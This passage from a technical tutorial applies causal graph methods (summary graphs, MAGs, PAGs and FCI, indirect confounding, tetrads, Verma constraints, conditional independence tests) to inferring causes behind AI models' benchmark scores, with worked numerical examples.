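The coefficient of Y2 is given by Wermuth's formula, α + γδ / (1 − λ²). It is +0.26, even though using more legal text lowers the score by 0.3.

The arrow in the MAG is correct, since the amount used does influence the score. The coefficient also correctly predicts that, among models with the same offer, those that used more legal text tend to score higher. But it is wrong as an estimate of what would happen if the developer made a team use more. In Zhang's terms, the arrow is invisible, so a careful reader of the MAG would know that confounding was possible. The double edge in the summary graph shows that confounding is present, because it follows from a DAG that contains the confounder.

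Adjusting for the offer (Y3) makes the distortion worse, because holding the offer fixed removes the part of the variation in use that is unrelated to the pipeline. Without Y3, the regression coefficient is the plain correlation of 0.12, which is too high by 0.42. Including Y3 raises the error to 0.56.

The offer also lets us recover the true effect of use on the score. Because the offer is random and affects the score only through use, its correlation with the score is αλ = −0.15 and its correlation with use is λ = 0.5. Dividing αλ by λ gives that effect, α = −0.3. Econometricians call the offer, Y3, an instrumental variable.

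This estimate assumes that there is no arrow from Y3 to Y1, and the data cannot support that assumption. The summary graph model and the MAG each have three coefficients or covariances to fit three correlations, so both fit perfectly, and nothing in the data favours −0.3 over +0.26. The evaluator has to know that the offer did not affect the score in any other way. It might have done so if, for example, teams that received large offers also received more computing time.

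With 100 models, the standard error of the instrumental estimate is about 0.22, so an estimate of −0.3 would be hard to distinguish from zero. The standard error of the regression coefficient is only 0.11, so the misleading +0.26 would usually look more reliable.

### Indirect confounding survives randomisation

Pipeline quality causes what Wermuth and Cox (2008), in *Distortion of effects caused by indirect confounding*, call direct confounding, because it is an unobserved variable that influences both the response and the explanatory variable of interest. Successful randomisation prevents this. If the developer had randomised the amount each team used, and not just the amount offered, pipeline quality could not have influenced use and there would be no double edge. Wermuth and Cox also describe indirect confounding, which can distort effects even in randomised experiments.

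Wermuth illustrates this with an example adapted from Robins and Wasserman, in which patients receive two treatments in succession. It needs only a few changes to the two-treatment example. The developer again draws the first amount of extra training, t1, at random, and t1 now also affects the second score directly. The second amount, t2, is random too, but the developer tends to give more to models with a poor first score. The hidden variable h is the same as before:

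y1 = 0.6 t1 + 0.6 h + e₁
t2 = −0.5 y1 + e₂
y2 = 0.2 t1 + 0.3 t2 + 0.7 h + e₃

All variables again have variance 1. Removing h gives the summary graph

t1 → y1 → t2 → y2,  t1 → y2,  y1 ↔ y2

The graph has no double edge, so neither treatment's effect on y2 suffers from direct confounding. But an analyst who wants the direct effect of t1 on y2, which is 0.20, cannot get it as the coefficient of t1 in any regression on the observed variables:

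| Other variables in the regression of y2 on t1 | Coefficient of t1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.11 |
| t2 | 0.13 |
| y1 | −0.19 |
| y1 and t2 | −0.19 |

If the regression includes no other variables, the coefficient of t1 is its total effect. This total includes an indirect effect of −0.09, which arises because models that did better on the first benchmark received less training later. In *Graphical Markov Models*, Wermuth and Cox (2014) call omitting an intermediate variable in this way under-conditioning. Adding y1 opens the path t1 → y1 ↔ y2, because y1 is a collider on it. Adding t2 without y1 opens the same path, because t2 is a descendant of y1.

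The MAG does not show the problem. Since y1 is an ancestor of y2 through t2, the MAG has y1 → y2 in place of the bidirected edge, and all its edges are arrows. The arrows into y2 have the coefficients from the last row's regression, which are −0.19 for t1, 0.66 for y1 and 0.30 for t2. Only the coefficient for t2 is the effect in the original equations.

The summary graph can be used to correct the coefficient of t1. In the regression on all three variables, the coefficient of y1 is 0.66, entirely because y1 carries information about h. At a given first score, more extra training implies a smaller contribution from h, so the coefficient of t1 is too low by 0.6 × 0.66 = 0.39. Adding this back to −0.19 gives 0.20. The evaluator can estimate the 0.6 by regressing y1 on t1, and the 0.66 comes from the regression on all three variables.

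Wermuth and Cox, in *On indirect confounding*, the preprint of their 2008 article, give a general criterion for graphs without double edges. An arrow K → B suffers from indirect confounding if another path joins B to K and meets two requirements:

- Its edges are all bidirected, except that the last one may be an arrow out of K.
- Every variable between the ends is an ancestor of B but not a parent of B.

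In the example, that path is y2 ↔ y1 ← t1. The distortion can vanish if several such paths happen to cancel.

Their numerical example has two hidden variables and four observed ones. Regression gives a coefficient of −0.37 for an effect that is actually 0.36, but correctly gives 0.30 for another. They point out that nothing looks unusual in the correlations between observed variables, none of which exceeds 0.68 in absolute value. An analyst without the graph would have no reason to trust one coefficient more than the other.

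Their correction applies to linear systems. Judea Pearl, who developed a set of rules called do-calculus for deriving the effects of interventions from a DAG, replied in a blog post, *Indirect Confounding and Causal Calculus* (posted by eb, 2015), that the problem takes only a few lines in general. In the notation above, the distribution of y2 if someone set both treatments would be

P(y2 | do(t1, t2)) = Σ P(y2 | t1, y1, t2) P(y1 | t1)

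where the sum runs over the values of y1. The formula needs no linearity, and with the numbers above it also gives 0.20. Pearl adds that it would still hold if t1 influenced t2 directly, or if a hidden variable affected both t1 and y1.

Wermuth and Cox had doubted that such a "virtual intervention" is much of a guide to a real one, in which more than one response may change. Pearl answered that the calculus predicts only what follows from the causal assumptions in the DAG. The disagreement matters to evaluators because a developer who changes the training data may also change other things. But the summary graph correction depends on the same DAG, so it does not reduce this risk.

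### Ribbonless graphs and MC graphs

Two larger classes of graph, MC graphs and ribbonless graphs, keep more information than summary graphs do. The statistician Jan Koster introduced MC graphs, which allow up to four edges between a pair of variables and undirected loops from a variable to itself. Richardson and Spirtes note that some MC graphs could not come from any DAG. Sadeghi therefore defined ribbonless graphs, which have no loops and can all result from marginalising and conditioning in a DAG. Sadeghi and Lauritzen explain that a small change turns any MC graph that comes from a DAG into a ribbonless graph with the same independences.

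| Graph | Edges between one pair | Does every missing edge stand for an independence? |
|---|---|---|
| MAG | At most one | Yes |
| Summary graph | One, or → with ↔ | Not always |
| Ribbonless graph | Several of different kinds | Not always |
| MC graph | Up to four, as well as loops | Not always |

The additional edges in a ribbonless graph are useful when there is selection. The analyst constructs the graph by adding edges using the same table but skipping the step that turns edges into full lines and arrows out of v. In the publication example, this keeps y1 ↔ y2, whereas the summary graph has y1 → y2 and doesn't show the hidden cause.

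A ribbonless graph can also have both an arrow and an undirected edge between the same pair of variables. Sadeghi uses this as a mark of over-conditioning, which is distortion from conditioning on a common effect. Suppose scale raises a model's maths score, and both help the model enter a curated list. Among listed models, the ribbonless graph has an arrow from scale to the score and an undirected edge between them. The summary graph and the MAG have only the undirected edge, so they don't show that scale influences the score.

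### Planning a study or reading the data

Sadeghi recommends summary graphs when the DAG is known, and MAGs when only a set of independences is known. An evaluator planning an experiment is usually closer to the first case, because they have a DAG, though perhaps a wrong one, and need to decide which variables to record or randomise.

In the legal-text example, the evaluator can see from the double edge between use and score, before collecting any data, that ordinary regression will not be enough. There are three alternatives. Using the random offer as an instrument gives a standard error of 0.22 for 100 models. Recording pipeline quality and including it in the regression, without the offer, would reduce the standard error to 0.10 if the record were accurate. Randomising the amount used would give about 0.11 and would not require anyone to measure the pipeline. Wermuth's *Graphical Markov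 Models* also suggests using summary graphs to compare studies that share a core set of variables, such as two audits of the same models where only one recorded the base model.

This use of a summary graph does not rely on faithfulness, because the analyst starts from the DAG rather than inferring it from independences. Wermuth and Cox regard faithfulness as irrelevant to most data analysis, where researchers already know something about the direction and strength of some effects. Wermuth adds that near-cancellations are common in real data.

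Someone with a public leaderboard and no trustworthy DAG is better off with a MAG. Different summary graphs can imply the same independences, and the additional edges that distinguish them rest on assumptions from outside the leaderboard. Summary graphs are also harder to estimate. Richardson and Spirtes point out that a summary graph can have more coefficients than the data can determine, and Wermuth knew of no condition that was both necessary and sufficient for determining them. The absence of double edges is sufficient, but it covers only graphs that show no direct confounding. For normal data, the parameters of a MAG are always identified, though they need not be causal effects.

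An evaluator with a tentative DAG can derive both graphs from it with the R package *ggm* (Marchetti, Drton and Sadeghi, 2026), which had a new release in August 2026. *Graphical Markov Models with Mixed Graphs in R* (Sadeghi and Marchetti, 2012) describes the package's functions that take a DAG and lists of hidden and selection variables and return the ribbonless, summary or ancestral graph. Another function checks whether a graph implies a given independence.

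For the experiment with two rounds of training, the summary graph shows that the coefficient of t1 needs correcting. The MAG has one missing edge, between t1 and t2, so the two amounts of training should be independent given the first score. If they are dependent, the developer did not assign the second round as planned, perhaps because staff gave more training to models that had already received a lot. If they are independent, the assignment has passed a check, but the evaluator still has no evidence about h, because the independence would hold without h.

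## What independences alone can and cannot identify

The evaluator in that experiment knew how staff had assigned the training, drew a graph from that knowledge and then checked one of the independences it implied. An analyst who has only a table of scores must instead infer a graph from the independences in those scores. Usually many MAGs imply the same independences, and the analyst can learn only what those MAGs have in common.

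### When two MAGs are equivalent

Two MAGs are Markov equivalent if m-separation gives the same independences for both. An analyst who uses only independences cannot tell equivalent MAGs apart, however much data there is.

Two DAGs are equivalent exactly when they have edges between the same pairs of variables and colliders at the same unshielded triples. A triple X – Y – Z is unshielded if Y has an edge with both X and Z, but X and Z have no edge with each other. Equivalent MAGs also meet both conditions, but Ali and colleagues show that two MAGs can meet both and not be equivalent.

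A version of their example fits model development. A developer draws an amount of extra training t at random, and it affects a score q. Staff react to q, and their reaction affects a later score y. A third score b is related to both q and y. Two MAGs with the same edges are

t → q → y, with q ↔ b ↔ y

t → q → y, with q ← b → y

In the first graph, b shares hidden causes with the other two scores. In the second, b influences them, perhaps because staff saw it before the other tests and reacted to it too. Both graphs have one unshielded collider, q on the path from t to b. Holding q fixed makes t and y independent in the first graph. In the second, holding q fixed opens the path t → q ← b → y, so the analyst must also hold b fixed to make t and y independent. The analyst can therefore use the data to tell the two graphs apart, even though the triple q – b – y is shielded.

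The path from t through q and b to y is a discriminating path because no edge joins t and y, and every variable between t and b is a collider and a parent of y. Such a path can determine whether b is a collider. Ali and colleagues prove that two MAGs are equivalent exactly when they have the same edges, ignoring marks, and the same "colliders with order". These are the unshielded colliders, plus those that discriminating paths identify step by step from colliders already identified.

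### What the marks in a PAG mean

A partial ancestral graph (PAG) summarises a whole class of equivalent MAGs. It has the same edges as they do, with an arrowhead or a tail wherever all of them agree and a circle, written here as o, wherever they differ. Without selection, the edges have these meanings:

| Edge in the PAG | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A influences B; a hidden common cause is also possible unless the arrow is visible |
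| A ↔ B | Neither influences the other, and they have a hidden common cause |
| A o→ B | B does not influence A; A may influence B, they may have a hidden common cause, or both |
| A o–o B | Any of the above, in either direction |

Knowledge from outside the data can shrink the class. *Towards Complete Causal Explanation with Expert Knowledge* (Venkateswaran and Perković, 2024) gives an example with four variables and 35 equivalent MAGs. An expert who knows that one variable does not cause another can discard 22 of them. The remaining 13 also share two arrows elsewhere in the graph that the expert did not specify.

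### How FCI builds a PAG

FCI (Fast Causal Inference) is an algorithm that builds a PAG from conditional independence tests. Colombo, Maathuis and colleagues (2011), in *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables*, describe its stages:

1. Draw an edge with a circle at each end between every pair of variables.
2. Test each pair for independence, first with nothing held fixed, then given one neighbour, then two, and so on. At the first independence, remove the edge and save the set of variables held fixed.
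3. For each unshielded triple X – Y – Z, put arrowheads at Y on both edges if Y is not in the set saved for X and Z.
4. Use these arrowheads to find variables further away that might separate a pair, and test the remaining edges given those variables too. Remove an edge if a test finds independence. Then erase all arrowheads and repeat step 3.
5. Apply ten rules that turn more circles into arrowheads or tails, until none of them applies.

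Step 3 works because a non-collider Y would leave the path from X to Z open unless Y were held fixed. Step 4 is needed because hidden variables can make it impossible to separate a pair using only its neighbours. Colombo and colleagues call this step computationally infeasible when the candidate sets contain more than about 30 variables, and propose a faster variant, RFCI, that skips it and sometimes returns a less informative graph. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, finds that the tests account for most of FCI's computation.

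One of the rules in step 5 applies when the edge between X and Y has an arrowhead at Y, the edge between Y and Z has a circle at Y, and no edge joins X and Z. The edge between Y and Z must then be Y → Z, because an arrowhead at Y would have made Y a collider, and step 3 would have found it. Another rule uses discriminating paths, as in the example with b. *Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* (Hahn, Zajak and colleagues, 2026) lists all ten rules.

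If faithfulness holds and every test gives the right answer, the result is correct and includes everything that independences can identify. For each remaining circle, the class contains one MAG with a tail there and another with an arrowhead.

### A chain of three benchmarks

Suppose a developer fine-tunes many models from one base model and varies two ingredients of the training data independently. Source A, maths text, helps with benchmarks 1 and 2. Source B, program code, helps with benchmarks 2 and 3. An auditor sees the three scores but not the training data. With every variable standardised and every loading equal to 0.6, the scores are

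S1 = 0.6 A + e₁,  S2 = 0.6 A + 0.6 B + e₂,  S3 = 0.6 B + e₃

S1 and S2 correlate at 0.36, as do S2 and S3. S1 and S3 have no source in common, so their correlation is 0.

FCI starts with circles everywhere and removes the edge between S1 and S3 at the first test, saving an empty set. The other two pairs stay dependent, with correlations of 0.36 on their own and 0.39 given the third score. Since S2 is not in the saved set, it gets two arrowheads. None of the later rules applies, and the PAG is

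S1 o→ S2 ←o S3

The PAG correctly shows that S2 influences neither of the other scores. Its circles leave four possible MAGs, because each of the two edges may be an arrow into S2 or a bidirected edge. Colombo and colleagues use the same structure to show what goes wrong if an analyst assumes that there are no hidden common causes. The PC algorithm makes that assumption and returns S1 → S2 ← S3, so the auditor would conclude that test scores S1 and S3 cause S2.

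Now suppose the auditor treats benchmark 2 as a measure of general ability and "controls for" it. The partial correlation of the other two scores is

ρ(S1,S3 | S2) = (0 − 0.36²) / (1 − 0.36²) ≈ −0.15

Adjusting for benchmark 2 has created this apparent trade-off between the skills that benchmarks 1 and 3 measure. Among models with the same score on benchmark 2, those that saw more maths text tend to have seen less code. Controlling for a benchmark reduces dependence between the other scores when one factor affects all the scores, but creates it when the benchmark is a common effect of separate sources. The auditor can't choose the right adjustment without some idea of the graph.

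### Scores that cannot influence one another

If the developer froze each model's weights before any test, no score can have influenced another. If nobody selected models by their results either, every edge between scores must come from something unobserved. The auditor can replace both circles with arrowheads, which leaves one MAG out of four:

S1 ↔ S2 ↔ S3

Those two arrowheads did not come from the independences. With four benchmarks in a row, the independences would have determined the marks at both ends of the middle edge, as in the two-treatment example, but not those at the outer ends of the row.

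In a table of this kind, a missing edge is more informative than an edge. An edge means that two scores are dependent and so have some hidden common cause, which already follows from their correlation without a graph. When all edges are bidirected, every variable between the ends of a path is a collider, so any path through other variables is closed when the analyst holds nothing fixed. Two scores without an edge between them are therefore independent in that case, and under faithfulness no hidden variable influences both. This rules out shared training data, a shared grader and any common cause nobody has thought of.

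Missing edges also limit how many scores each remaining cause can affect. A hidden cause of three scores would produce an edge between each pair of them. The chain lacks one of these edges, so no cause affects all three scores, and there must be at least two causes. If four scores formed a ring, with neighbours dependent and opposite scores independent, there would have to be at least four causes.

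In such a table, two scores joined by a bidirected edge stay dependent whatever other scores the analyst holds fixed. A plain correlation of zero is therefore the only sound reason to remove an edge, and FCI's conditional tests can only remove edges by mistake. It would be better to turn these tests off and read the graph directly from the correlations.

Public leaderboards rarely contain uncorrelated benchmarks. All 66 pairs among Zhu's twelve benchmarks were positively correlated. To find missing edges, an analyst has to hold the broadest causes fixed, for example by comparing only fine-tuned versions of one base model. This conditioning is safe because the base model is a cause of the scores, not an effect. Even then, a correlation near zero may come from two causes that cancel or from too few models. Hahn and colleagues warn that a weak test may fail to reject independence, and that one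 such error can spread through the rest of the graph.

### One factor behind every score

Let a single factor, say general ability, affect four scores with a loading of 0.8 each. Every pair then correlates at 0.8² = 0.64. When all correlations equal r, holding k other scores fixed leaves a partial correlation of

r / (1 + k r)

The partial correlation between two scores is 0.39 with one other score held fixed and 0.28 with both others held fixed. It never reaches zero, because each score is a noisy proxy for the factor. With twelve such scores, any two would have a partial correlation of 0.09 given the other ten. In a sample of a hundred models, a test would usually fail to detect a correlation that small, and FCI could wrongly delete the edge between the two scores.

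With perfect tests, FCI would remove no edges. It would find no unshielded triples, and so no colliders to orient, and the PAG would have an edge with two circles between every pair of scores. Richardson, Evans and colleagues (2017), in *Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs*, call this output "maximally uninformative". For three scores, 19 MAGs fit it even if selection is ruled out. If we also know that no score influences another, only one of the 19 remains, the triangle of bidirected edges. As noted earlier, this graph is the same whether one source affects all three scores or each pair has its own source.

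Evans (2014), in *Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks*, proves that adding more kinds of edge would not solve this, because each edge joins only two variables and hidden causes can affect larger groups in too many ways. Twelve benchmarks have 66 pairs, which allows 2⁶⁶ graphs with bidirected edges, but there are at least 2⁹²⁴ patterns of hidden causes. Evans instead proposes hyper-edges, which each join all the variables that one hidden cause affects. A single source behind three scores is then one hyper-edge, while three sources that each affect two of the scores are three ordinary edges.

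The two causal models allow different data. Suppose three pass/fail tests always agree, with half the AI models passing all three and half failing all three. A single source shared by all three tests can produce this pattern, but three independent sources, each shared by only two tests, cannot.

*Margins of discrete Bayesian networks* (2015) notes that a hyper-edge containing every variable puts no constraint on the data. An analyst therefore cannot refute the hypothesis that a single hidden cause affects every variable without assuming something about that cause. The analyst can either try to refute hypotheses about causes shared by only some of the variables, or assume a particular form for the common factor and test whether the data fit it.

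### How far a hidden cause must reach

Separate pairwise causes cannot push three correlations above 0.5 all at once, as shown earlier for normal data. A similar calculation works for any number of scores. Standardise n scores and add them up. If their mean correlation is r̄, the total has variance n + n(n − 1) r̄. Now suppose that the hidden causes are independent of one another and that none of them reaches more than k scores. In a linear model, a cause with loadings λ₁, …, λₖ contributes (λ₁ + … + λₖ)² to the variance of the total. This is at most k times λ₁² + … + λₖ², its contribution to the variances of the separate scores. Those variances sum to n, so the variance of the total is at most kn, and

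r̄ ≤ (k − 1) / (n − 1)

For three scores and pairwise causes, the limit is 0.5. If the three correlations are equal, none of them can be higher than that.

The limit also holds without linearity, which only shortens the derivation. Any score that depends on independent causes splits into uncorrelated parts, one for each combination of causes. At most k scores can share a part that involves a hidden cause, so the same argument applies to each part. The limit therefore also covers pass/fail results and rank correlations. It does not require faithfulness, but it assumes that no score influences another and that nobody selected the models by their results.

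Zhu's twelve benchmarks had a mean rank correlation of 0.79. If every hidden cause reached at most nine benchmarks, the mean could be no higher than 8/11, or 0.73, so at least one must reach ten or more. Sampling error might explain the gap between 0.73 and 0.79, but it is less likely to explain the gap between 0.79 and 0.64, the limit for causes that reach at most eight. Many narrow overlaps, such as leaked questions shared by two or three benchmarks, cannot be the whole explanation. The broad cause could still be general ability, scale or progress over time.

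A broad cause also need not affect every score. In the example with four scores, four causes that each affect a different set of three could produce exactly the same correlations as the single factor, because the correlation of 0.64 is just below the limit of 2/3 for such causes.

Correlations are of no use for results that have no order, such as which wrong answer a model chose. Steudel and Ay (2010), in *Information-theoretic inference of common ancestors*, derive a condition that covers these as well. It uses entropy H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A test that half the models pass has an entropy of 1 bit. For n results and a chosen number c, if

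(H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ)) / c > H(X₁, …, Xₙ)

then more than c of the results have a common ancestor. Three tests that each pass half the models have separate entropies that sum to 3 bits. If their joint entropy is below 1.5 bits, something must influence all three. *Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2012) illustrates the condition with languages. If the vocabularies of three languages overlap enough, a single earlier language must have influenced all of them.

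The condition allows hidden variables of any number and kind, and it does not require faithfulness. But the common ancestor may be one of the results, so the analyst again needs to know that none of the results influenced the others.

The entropy condition is less sensitive than the limit on mean correlation. Suppose one hidden factor determines three pass/fail results, apart from errors that are equally likely on each test. The joint entropy then falls below 1.5 bits only when all three tests agree on at least about 93% of models, which means pairwise correlations of about 0.90. A mean correlation above 0.5 is enough to rule out an explanation using only causes shared by two tests. When the entropy condition holds, it also gives a minimum entropy for the common ancestors. If the tests agreed on 98% of models, that minimum would be 0.65 bits.

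Results can be strongly dependent even when no single cause affects all of them. Steudel and Ay give an example with three hidden sources, each affecting two of three results. Each source equals +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each result is the product of its two sources. Any two results determine the third, but each pair is independent, so FCI would remove every edge in its first round of tests and miss all three hidden causes. Faithfulness fails here without requiring the sizes of different effects to balance precisely.

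### Vanishing tetrads

An analyst who is willing to assume a linear model can test for a single factor directly. If four scores depend on one factor with loadings λ₁ to λ₄, and on nothing else in common, the correlation of scores i and j is λᵢλⱼ. It follows that

ρ₁₂ρ₃₄ = ρ₁₃ρ₂₄ = ρ₁₄ρ₂₃

since each product equals λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄. The differences between these products are called tetrads, and a single factor makes all of them vanish. With loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, for example, each product is 0.302, although the correlations range from 0.42 to 0.72.

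If tests 1 and 2 also share a grader whose leniency varies between models, and this adds 0.10 to their correlation, the first product rises to 0.344 while the other two stay at 0.302. The MAG is still the same complete graph, but the tetrad products are no longer all equal, so one factor cannot explain the correlations.

The tetrads among the first four tests cannot show whether the extra cause is shared by tests 1 and 2 or by tests 3 and 4, because either would change only the first product. A fifth test that depends only on the general factor can settle this. If the tetrads among tests 1, 3, 4 and 5 all vanish, the extra dependence is between tests 1 and 2. It need not come from a shared grader, though, because two correlated abilities, one affecting tests 1 and 2 and the other affecting tests 3, 4 and 5, can produce exactly the same correlations.

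Linearity is a strong assumption for benchmark scores. Suppose strong models all score close to 100% on one benchmark and weak models all score close to zero on another. The two scores then vary with ability over different parts of its range, and the tetrads can fail to vanish even though ability is the only common cause. An analyst who assumed linearity would then look for a second common cause that does not exist.

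The opposite inference, from vanishing tetrads to a single factor, needs a stronger form of faithfulness. *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (Ng, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses generalised faithfulness, the assumption that the data satisfy no equality constraints of any kind beyond those the graph implies. This assumption is needed because the four causes that each miss a different score can make all six correlations equal, and every tetrad then vanishes by coincidence. As with ordinary faithfulness, near-coincidences are a greater practical worry than exact ones.

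Ng and colleagues also criticise FCI for giving no information about how hidden variables relate to one another. Their method assumes a linear model with normal noise, in which only hidden variables influence the scores. It searches for the structure with the fewest free parameters that can reproduce the observed covariances. With unlimited data, it finds a structure with the same equality constraints as the true one, including tetrads. Different structures can share all these constraints, so Ng and colleagues restrict the hidden structure to narrow the result further.

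### Verma constraints

Some constraints appear only when an analyst reweights the data, and these do not require linearity. In the earlier example of indirect confounding, the developer draws t1 at random and a hidden variable h affects both scores. Suppose now that staff look at t1 as well as y1 when they choose t2, and that t1 has no direct effect on y2.

No conditioning set makes any two of the four observed variables independent, so FCI returns a complete graph of circles. The data nevertheless satisfy a constraint. As Richardson and colleagues explain, the sum

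Σ P(y2 | t1, y1, t2) P(y1 | t1)

over the values of y1 does not depend on t1. This is called a Verma constraint. The sum, which also appeared in Pearl's reply to Wermuth and Cox, gives the effect of setting both treatments. It is a case of the g-formula, which James Robins introduced in 1986. If t1 affects y2 only through y1 and t2, then setting t2 leaves t1 with no route to y2.

If we keep the earlier coefficients but remove the direct effect of t1, regressing y2 on the other three variables gives t1 a coefficient of −0.39. Averaging over y1, as in the earlier correction, adds back 0.39 and removes the dependence on t1. The two terms cancel for any choice of coefficients because of the graph's structure.

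An evaluator who already has this graph can use the constraint to test whether the graph wrongly omits an arrow from t1 to y2. If the sum depends on t1, something in the graph is wrong, such as the omission of that arrow or the assumption that t1 was random. If the sum does not depend on t1, the evaluator again needs generalised faithfulness to conclude that t1 has no direct effect on y2, because some other error in the graph could cancel out a direct effect.

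Verma constraints depend on arrows between observed variables, so they are useful for records of staged development, in which earlier results affect later training. The graph for a table of scores from frozen models contains only bidirected edges and implies no Verma constraints, so the analyst can use only tetrads and limits on how many scores each hidden cause can affect.

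## Finite samples: how tests and search algorithms perform when the answer is known

The examples so far used exact correlations. An auditor with results from fifty or a hundred models has only estimates, and has to decide for each one whether the true correlation could be zero.

### The Fisher z test

For normal data, analysts usually test conditional independence by testing for a zero partial correlation, as *Pair-copula Bayesian networks* (2012) notes. Let r be the estimated partial correlation between two scores across n models, with m other variables held fixed. The test uses Fisher's transformation

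z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

which is approximately normal with standard error 1/√(n − m − 3). At the 5% level, the analyst rejects independence if |z| × √(n − m − 3) is above 1.96. Each variable held fixed therefore costs only one observation, a result that *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm* credits to Fisher. The larger cost of conditioning is that partial correlations are often small, and small correlations need many models. The table assumes that the models are independent of one another.

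| Dependence to detect | True value | Chance with 50 models | Chance with 100 models | Models needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring scores in the chain of three benchmarks | 0.36 | 73% | 96% | 59 |
| Two scores with one cause, after adjusting for a noisy measure of it | 0.14 | 17% | 30% | 375 |
| Two of twelve scores with one common factor, given the other ten | 0.09 | 8% | 13% | 1,060 |

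In the chain, S1 and S3 are independent and the other two pairs are not. FCI would get all three of its first tests right only about half the time with fifty models, and almost 90% of the time with a hundred. More models can't raise this above 95%, because a test at the 5% level finds a false dependence between S1 and S3 in one sample out of twenty.

### Adjusting for a noisy measure of the cause

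The second row of the table comes from two scores, A and B, that each load 0.6 on a hidden cause F and have nothing else in common. The analyst has a measure P of that cause, such as parameter count as a measure of scale. Its reliability is 0.7, meaning that F accounts for 70% of its variance and the rest is noise. Each score then correlates at 0.6 × √0.7, or about 0.50, with P, and

ρ(A,B | P) = (0.36 − 0.36 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.36 × 0.7) = 0.108 / 0.748 ≈ 0.14

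With 4,576 independent models, this remainder would be almost ten standard errors from zero. An analyst who treated P as if it were F would wrongly conclude that the scores have a second common cause. The test result would be correct, because A and B are dependent given P, so adding more models would make the analyst more confident in the wrong conclusion.

With fifty independent models, the test would miss the remainder 83% of the time, and the analyst would conclude that P explains everything the scores share. This example has no second cause, but the test would usually have missed a weak one too.

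An analyst who knows that the reliability is 0.7 can correct for it by dividing the product ρ(A,P) ρ(B,P) by 0.7 wherever it occurs in the formula, which brings the partial correlation to zero. But the result is sensitive to the assumed reliability, since assuming 0.8 leaves a partial correlation of 0.07 and assuming 0.6 gives −0.10.

The same arithmetic applies to Kearns's result for the BBH subtasks, whose average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after adjustment for parameter count. A single cause with loadings of 0.8 would produce both averages if parameter count measured it with a reliability of about 0.48. The remaining correlation is therefore weak evidence for a second cause unless someone can show that parameter count is more reliable than that.

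### Fine-tunes of one base model are not independent units

Fisher's standard error assumes that each model is a separate draw from the same population. Fine-tunes of one base model share its pretraining, so the twentieth fine-tune adds much less information than the first.

Suppose a table has 1,000 models, twenty from each of fifty base models. The two scores are unrelated, but 80% of the variance in each comes from differences between base models. Among only fifty base models, the scores will correlate somewhat by chance, and the fine-tunes repeat that accidental pattern twenty times over. The variance of the estimated correlation is larger than Fisher's formula implies by a factor of

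1 + (20 − 1) × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 13.2

The 1,000 models have an effective sample size of about 76, and a test that should give 5% false positives gives about 59%. If base models accounted for all the variance, the effective sample size would be exactly 50, however many fine-tunes the table contained.

An analyst can average the scores within each lineage, or compute standard errors by resampling whole lineages. The analyst can also compare only fine-tunes of the same base model, but this removes the base model as a possible shared cause, so it answers a different question. Lineages may also depend on one another, for example if a developer trained one base model on another's outputs.

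### No test works for every distribution

The Fisher test also assumes that the relations are linear. A more flexible test can relax this assumption, but Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that every test needs some assumptions. Suppose a test of whether X and Y are independent given a continuous variable Z has a false positive rate of at most 5% for every distribution in which they are independent given Z. Then it detects dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever the dependent distribution, which is no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

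The proof starts with a distribution in which X and Y are dependent given Z, with X and Z written as binary numbers. It cuts both off after many digits and attaches the digits of X to the end of Z. The new Z is almost identical to the old one, but its exact value determines X. Given the new Z, X therefore adds no information about Y, which makes the two conditionally independent. The change is too small to affect the test much, so the test rejects about as often as before. If it detected the original dependence more than 5% of the time, its false positive rate is now above 5%.

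*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example, in which two variables each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of Z, plus noise. The two variables look strongly dependent, and Z looks irrelevant, unless the analyst knows which digit of Z to check.

The theorem does not apply when Z takes only a few values, because the analyst can test for independence separately within each one. This is possible when comparing fine-tunes of the same base model, if each base model has enough of them, but usually not when adjusting for parameter count, since few models have exactly the same count. The theorem also does not apply to unconditional tests, which hold nothing fixed. If the units are independent, the analyst can shuffle one column of scores many times to see how large a correlation chance alone produces. For scores from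 frozen models, unconditional tests are the only ones needed to find the missing edges.

### What the more flexible tests assume

Shah and Peters propose a regression-based test, the generalised covariance measure. The analyst predicts X from Z and Y from Z by any suitable method, multiplies the two prediction errors for each unit, and tests whether the average product is zero. The main assumption is that both predictions are accurate enough for the product of their mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n. To show how this can fail, Shah and Peters simulated X and Y as the same wavy function of Z plus separate noise. At each sample size they tried (100, 1,000 and 10,000), a rapid enough wave pushed the false positive rate above 5%.

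The regression test handles one problem that the Fisher test does not. Suppose X and Y are each Z multiplied by separate normal noise, so that Z affects only how widely they vary. X and Y are independent given Z, but in large samples the Fisher test would reject this independence about 26% of the time. Something similar could happen with two benchmarks whose scores vary more among small models than among large ones.

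The regression test averages over Z, so it can miss dependence whose sign changes with Z. He and colleagues simulated two variables whose correlation given Z follows a sine wave, positive for some values of Z and negative for others. The average is zero, so the test has nothing to detect. Kernel tests can find this dependence because they compare units with similar values of Z, but the analyst has to choose how wide a range counts as similar. If the range is too wide, the positive and negative parts cancel, and if it is too narrow, each comparison has too little data.

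Kernel tests also rely on accurate predictions from Z. If the predictions are inaccurate, part of Z's influence remains in both sets of prediction errors and makes them dependent, much as a noisy proxy leaves part of the common cause in both scores. In one of He and colleagues' simulations, a kernel test that should have given 5% false positives gave 21% when the predictions and the dependence it was designed to detect involved the same component of Z, and 10% when they involved different components. Choosing the kernel that makes the test most sensitive can increase false positives further, because that kernel may pick up the dependence left in the prediction errors. Using separate data to fit the predictions does not solve the problem.

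A newer test, from *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026), adapts its kernel as data arrive. On He and colleagues' hard cases, it controlled false positives reasonably well and had reliable power. Competing methods controlled false positives when they had the true conditional distribution, but had problems with false positives, power or both when they had to estimate it.

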